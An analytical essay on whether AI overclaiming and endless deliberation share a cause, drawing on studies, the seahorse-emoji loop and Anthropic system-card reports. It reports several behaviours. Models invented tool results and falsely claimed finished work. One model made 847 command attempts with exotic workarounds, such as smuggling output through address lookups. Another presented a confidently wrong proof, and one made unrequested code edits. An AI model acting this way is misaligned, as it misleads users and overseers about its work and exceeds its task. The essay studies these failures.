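*Don't Overthink It* warns that methods for shortening reasoning often don't account for hallucination and might make it worse. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* They gave models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying passage and measured how often each model said so. One method, L1, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to either match a requested length ("Exact") or stay within it ("Max").

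| Original model | Admitted that the question was unanswerable: original | L1-Exact | L1-Max | Average tokens: original | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 1,125 | 395 | 409 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 373 | 362 | 343 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 523 | 373 | 326 |

The smallest model generated much less text, and its responses far less often included an admission that it couldn't answer, so overclaiming seems to have replaced endless deliberation. Qwen3-8B also generated much less text, but its responses included such admissions slightly more often, so shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily increase fabrication.

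Two other training methods moved response length and admissions in opposite directions. Zeng and colleagues trained the 7B model on pairs of responses in which the better one was also shorter. Its average response to the unanswerable questions shrank from 373 tokens to 231, while admissions rose from 60.2% to 63.4%. Thinkless, which trains a model to choose when to reason at length, had the opposite effect on another 1.5B model. Responses grew from 487 tokens to 691, and admissions fell from 53.2% to 36.4%.

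These results are easier to explain if how long a model reasons and how readily it says it can't answer depend partly on separate tendencies, and each method changes those tendencies differently. A single change in confidence that makes models stop sooner and overclaim more would not easily explain them. But the comparison with the original models can't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because L1 also involves extra training. A model with the same extra training but no length target might have become just as unlikely to say that it couldn't answer.

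Zeng and colleagues did not measure calibration, and *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares its models only by accuracy and length. It is therefore unclear whether the smallest L1 models became more confident, which a worse confidence signal could explain, or just more willing to answer when unsure, which a lower threshold for answering would be enough to explain.

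## Cases from deployed models

Deployed models sometimes express false certainty and fail to stop in the same response. Which comes first is a clue to whether one leads to the other. In the best-known case, the false certainty came first.

### The missing seahorse

There is no seahorse emoji, although many people think they remember one. In 2025, people found that asking ChatGPT about it could produce a long, confused reply. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a reply that gave many different emojis and repeatedly changed course: "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." *llms and the seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5, Claude and other models all treated the emoji as real.

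*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests two reasons for the mistake. The models' training text may include claims by people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or the models may have generalised from the many other sea animals that have emojis, as people perhaps did too.

The mistake alone doesn't explain why the reply goes on so long. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives an explanation it credits to Brian Huang. Before a model produces a token, it builds a list of numbers, and its last layer compares it with a list for each token it can write. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches that combination, so the model tends to produce the closest one.

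A toy version uses three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The model builds (1, 1, 1), then scores each option by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products.

| Option | Its numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The model therefore writes a horse or fish emoji. That emoji then becomes part of the model's input and is plainly not a seahorse, so the model writes a correction and tries again. Each failure is some evidence that a seahorse emoji doesn't exist, but the model seems to treat it as a slip.

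The model's confidence that the emoji exists is too high, while its confidence in each emoji it has just written is rightly low. A false feeling of knowing similarly keeps people searching for a name they never learned. This case is a problem for the simple bias account, which attributes endless deliberation to a signal that is too low. Here, lowering the model's confidence that the emoji exists should reduce the overclaiming and shorten the search.

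Other chatbots' replies fit this explanation. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI calmly answered that there was no such emoji. They also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon, so they may have gotten the right answer from the web or newer training text. But they differ from ChatGPT in many other ways. A more informative test would be to tell ChatGPT that the emoji doesn't exist, ask for it anyway and see whether the loop returns.

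### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a stranger kind of loop that appeared during training. It calls the behaviour "answer thrashing". In its example, the model was calculating the area of a triangle and reached the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives an area of 24, but wrote 48. It noticed the mistake, worked out 24 again and wrote 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later, "I think a demon has possessed me." It derived 24 one last time, then gave 48 as its final answer.

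Anthropic often saw this on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. For the triangle, the key had 48, so training rewarded the model for writing 48. The model's internal activity supports this explanation. When the researchers traced what contributed to the 48, they found a feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem. A second tool, which puts internal activity into words, described the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48.

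A conflict between two strong tendencies explains the model's wavering better than low confidence does. In the log-odds of the worked example, suppose the calculation adds 4 in favour of 24 and the memorised answer adds 4 in favour of 48. The total is zero, or even odds, the same as for a thinker with no evidence, so a single confidence reading can't distinguish the two. Removing the memorised answer would distinguish them, because it would leave the conflicted thinker 98% sure of 24 and the one with no evidence still at even odds. Researchers could try this by suppressing the "say 48" feature.

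Even this may overstate the role of doubt. In the passages Anthropic quotes, the model keeps correctly calculating 24 but errs when it states the answer. That is closer to decoupling, since something other than the calculation controls what the model writes.

Evidence from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes low confidence an even less likely explanation. Anthropic found that this model thrashed on names in code as well as on answers, and now thinks memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on these examples, describes a trace in which the model was trying to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Doubt about a fact can't easily explain that error. In another example, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts after working out that the answer was 405 or 810, so it may also have been unsure which of those two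 was right.

The model's internal activity does reflect the error. When Anthropic averaged this activity over 40 examples, patterns it associates with stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered. However, these patterns do not measure confidence. In Opus 4.6, a feature that Anthropic links to panic was active during thrashing, but also during many long traces with no visible distress.

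In thrashing, as with the seahorse, the model first makes a false statement and then fails to stop. In the triangle example, it also ends with a second false statement. Both failures here come from a memorised answer rather than a faulty confidence signal, so correcting the answer key might prevent both without changing how the model judges its own answers.

Thrashing is also rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies roughly one in 3,000 for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovers, though it sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer. Ordinary users are unlikely to see thrashing, since Anthropic found none in pilot use of Opus 4.6. It is a poor guide to ordinary overthinking, in which most checks confirm the answer the model already has.

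### When the long search comes first

In a trace Anthropic describes from Mythos Preview, the failures came in the opposite order. The model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. It quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified, but attempted a proof anyway. It wrote that it was giving up, but carried on. It then switched to a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero, and went over this approach 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

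A confidence threshold that falls with time could explain both this and DeepSeek-R1's unfounded value for *a*, but Mythos Preview's internal activity complicates that explanation. A pattern associated with desperation rose during the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled on the trivial version, and rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work. Patterns associated with hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented the final proof. If the model had only lowered its standards, one might expect signs of doubt to remain. But the patterns could also reflect the tone of the model's writing, since a finished proof normally sounds confident whether or not it is right.

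In another of Anthropic's examples, the same model had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts. After the first dozen or so commands failed, it tried increasingly exotic workarounds, such as writing the output into file names and sending it through internet address lookups. Then it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

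This was an extreme failure to stop, but the model did not overclaim at the end. A rule to stop when progress was too slow would have prevented most of the 847 attempts. The two cases may have ended differently because the model could mistake the trivial inequality for a proof, whereas the tool returned nothing that could pass for an answer.

Anthropic chose both traces to illustrate signs of distress, so they don't show how often long searches end with the model making something up. The written reasoning also may not reveal why the model continued. Its code comment "This is getting desperate" might describe why it tried again, or might just be a common phrase in text about repeated failure.

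### Did the failures change together between versions?

Developers' figures for successive models cover many more responses than these cases do. If one signal caused both overconfidence and endless deliberation, changing it should usually have a visible effect on both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 allows a second comparison, with its predecessor Mythos 5.

| Change of model | Overclaiming | Failure to stop |
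|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Better net score on factual questions; fewer invented tool results | Answer thrashing about 70% rarer |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | More wrong answers to factual questions; fewer false claims of finished work | Fewer responses with ten or more changes of answer |

In the first comparison, both failures became less common. The improvement in tool use is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic picked test requests on which Opus 4.6 tended to invent things. Of these requests, 500 needed a missing tool and 500 lacked necessary context. Still, earlier models often made up tool results, while Mythos Preview consistently pointed out that it didn't have the tool.

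The second comparison is harder to interpret. On a test of facts from 41 topics, without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. The net score changed little because the additional right and wrong answers roughly offset each other. For example, a model that is right on 65% of questions and wrong on 8% scores 0.57, as does one that is right on 75% and wrong on 18%.

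Anthropic also counted training responses in which the model settled on an answer and then changed it at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of any model measured. One would expect fewer reversals and more wrong answers if the model had become more confident, or had started to accept answers with less confidence.

However, Mythos 5.1 became less likely to claim to have finished a task when it had not. This result comes from simulated conversations, in about 4,100 investigations per model. A general rise in confidence should have made such false claims more common. Guessing at facts and misreporting work therefore seem to have at least partly different causes, although both count as overclaiming.

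Mythos 5.1 also made more false statements of a kind that has little to do with confidence. It was more likely than other recent Claude models to write that the moon landing was faked when the operator's instructions pushed it to. In its reasoning traces, it identified such claims as false but treated the request as low in harm.

The count of reversals also doesn't include repeated checking, the most common form of excess reasoning. A model that checked the same correct answer 50 times would have no reversals. Anthropic measured the three behaviors under different conditions. It counted reversals during training, tested factual answers on the finished model, and tested claims of finished work with simulated users.

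Even with better measures, comparing versions would be weak evidence about causes, because developers change the training data, the rewards and much else at once. A team that corrected its answer keys and separately penalised false reports could reduce both failures in the same release without changing a training signal common to both. These figures also come from a single developer, Anthropic, which has since announced a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer model generates text up to 30% faster, but that doesn't show whether it stops deliberating sooner.

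Anthropic ran an automated analysis of about 20,000 conversations with Mythos 5.1 on its chat service. The model's tone was negative in 1.5% of them, and inaccurate or invented information was the reason in 15.9% of those, or about 0.24% of all conversations. Invented information that nobody noticed would probably not have changed the tone, so the 0.24% figure doesn't measure how often the model overclaims.

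### More effort from the same model

Changing one setting in one model avoids most of these problems. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on difficult factual questions, turning on its reasoning mode improved the net score. Another setting, which encouraged the model to put more effort into each question, raised the number of right answers but lowered the net score, so wrong answers must have increased by more. If the extra answers replaced abstentions, fewer than half of them were right.

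On these questions, some reasoning reduced overclaiming but further reasoning increased it, which is consistent with Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA. Anthropic chose the effort setting, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would have stopped reasoning sooner based on its own confidence.

Extra effort caused a different problem in programming. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, scored best at medium effort on FrontierCode, a set of 150 software tasks. Anthropic found that its code kept getting more correct at higher settings, but that it also made more small changes nobody had asked for, such as editing a documentation page. The test counts any change outside the task as a failure. The model went past the point where the user wanted it to stop, but this was not endless deliberation, because the code was still improving. An instruction to be brief reduced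 the extra changes, so the model may have misjudged how much work the user wanted rather than doubted that its code was right.
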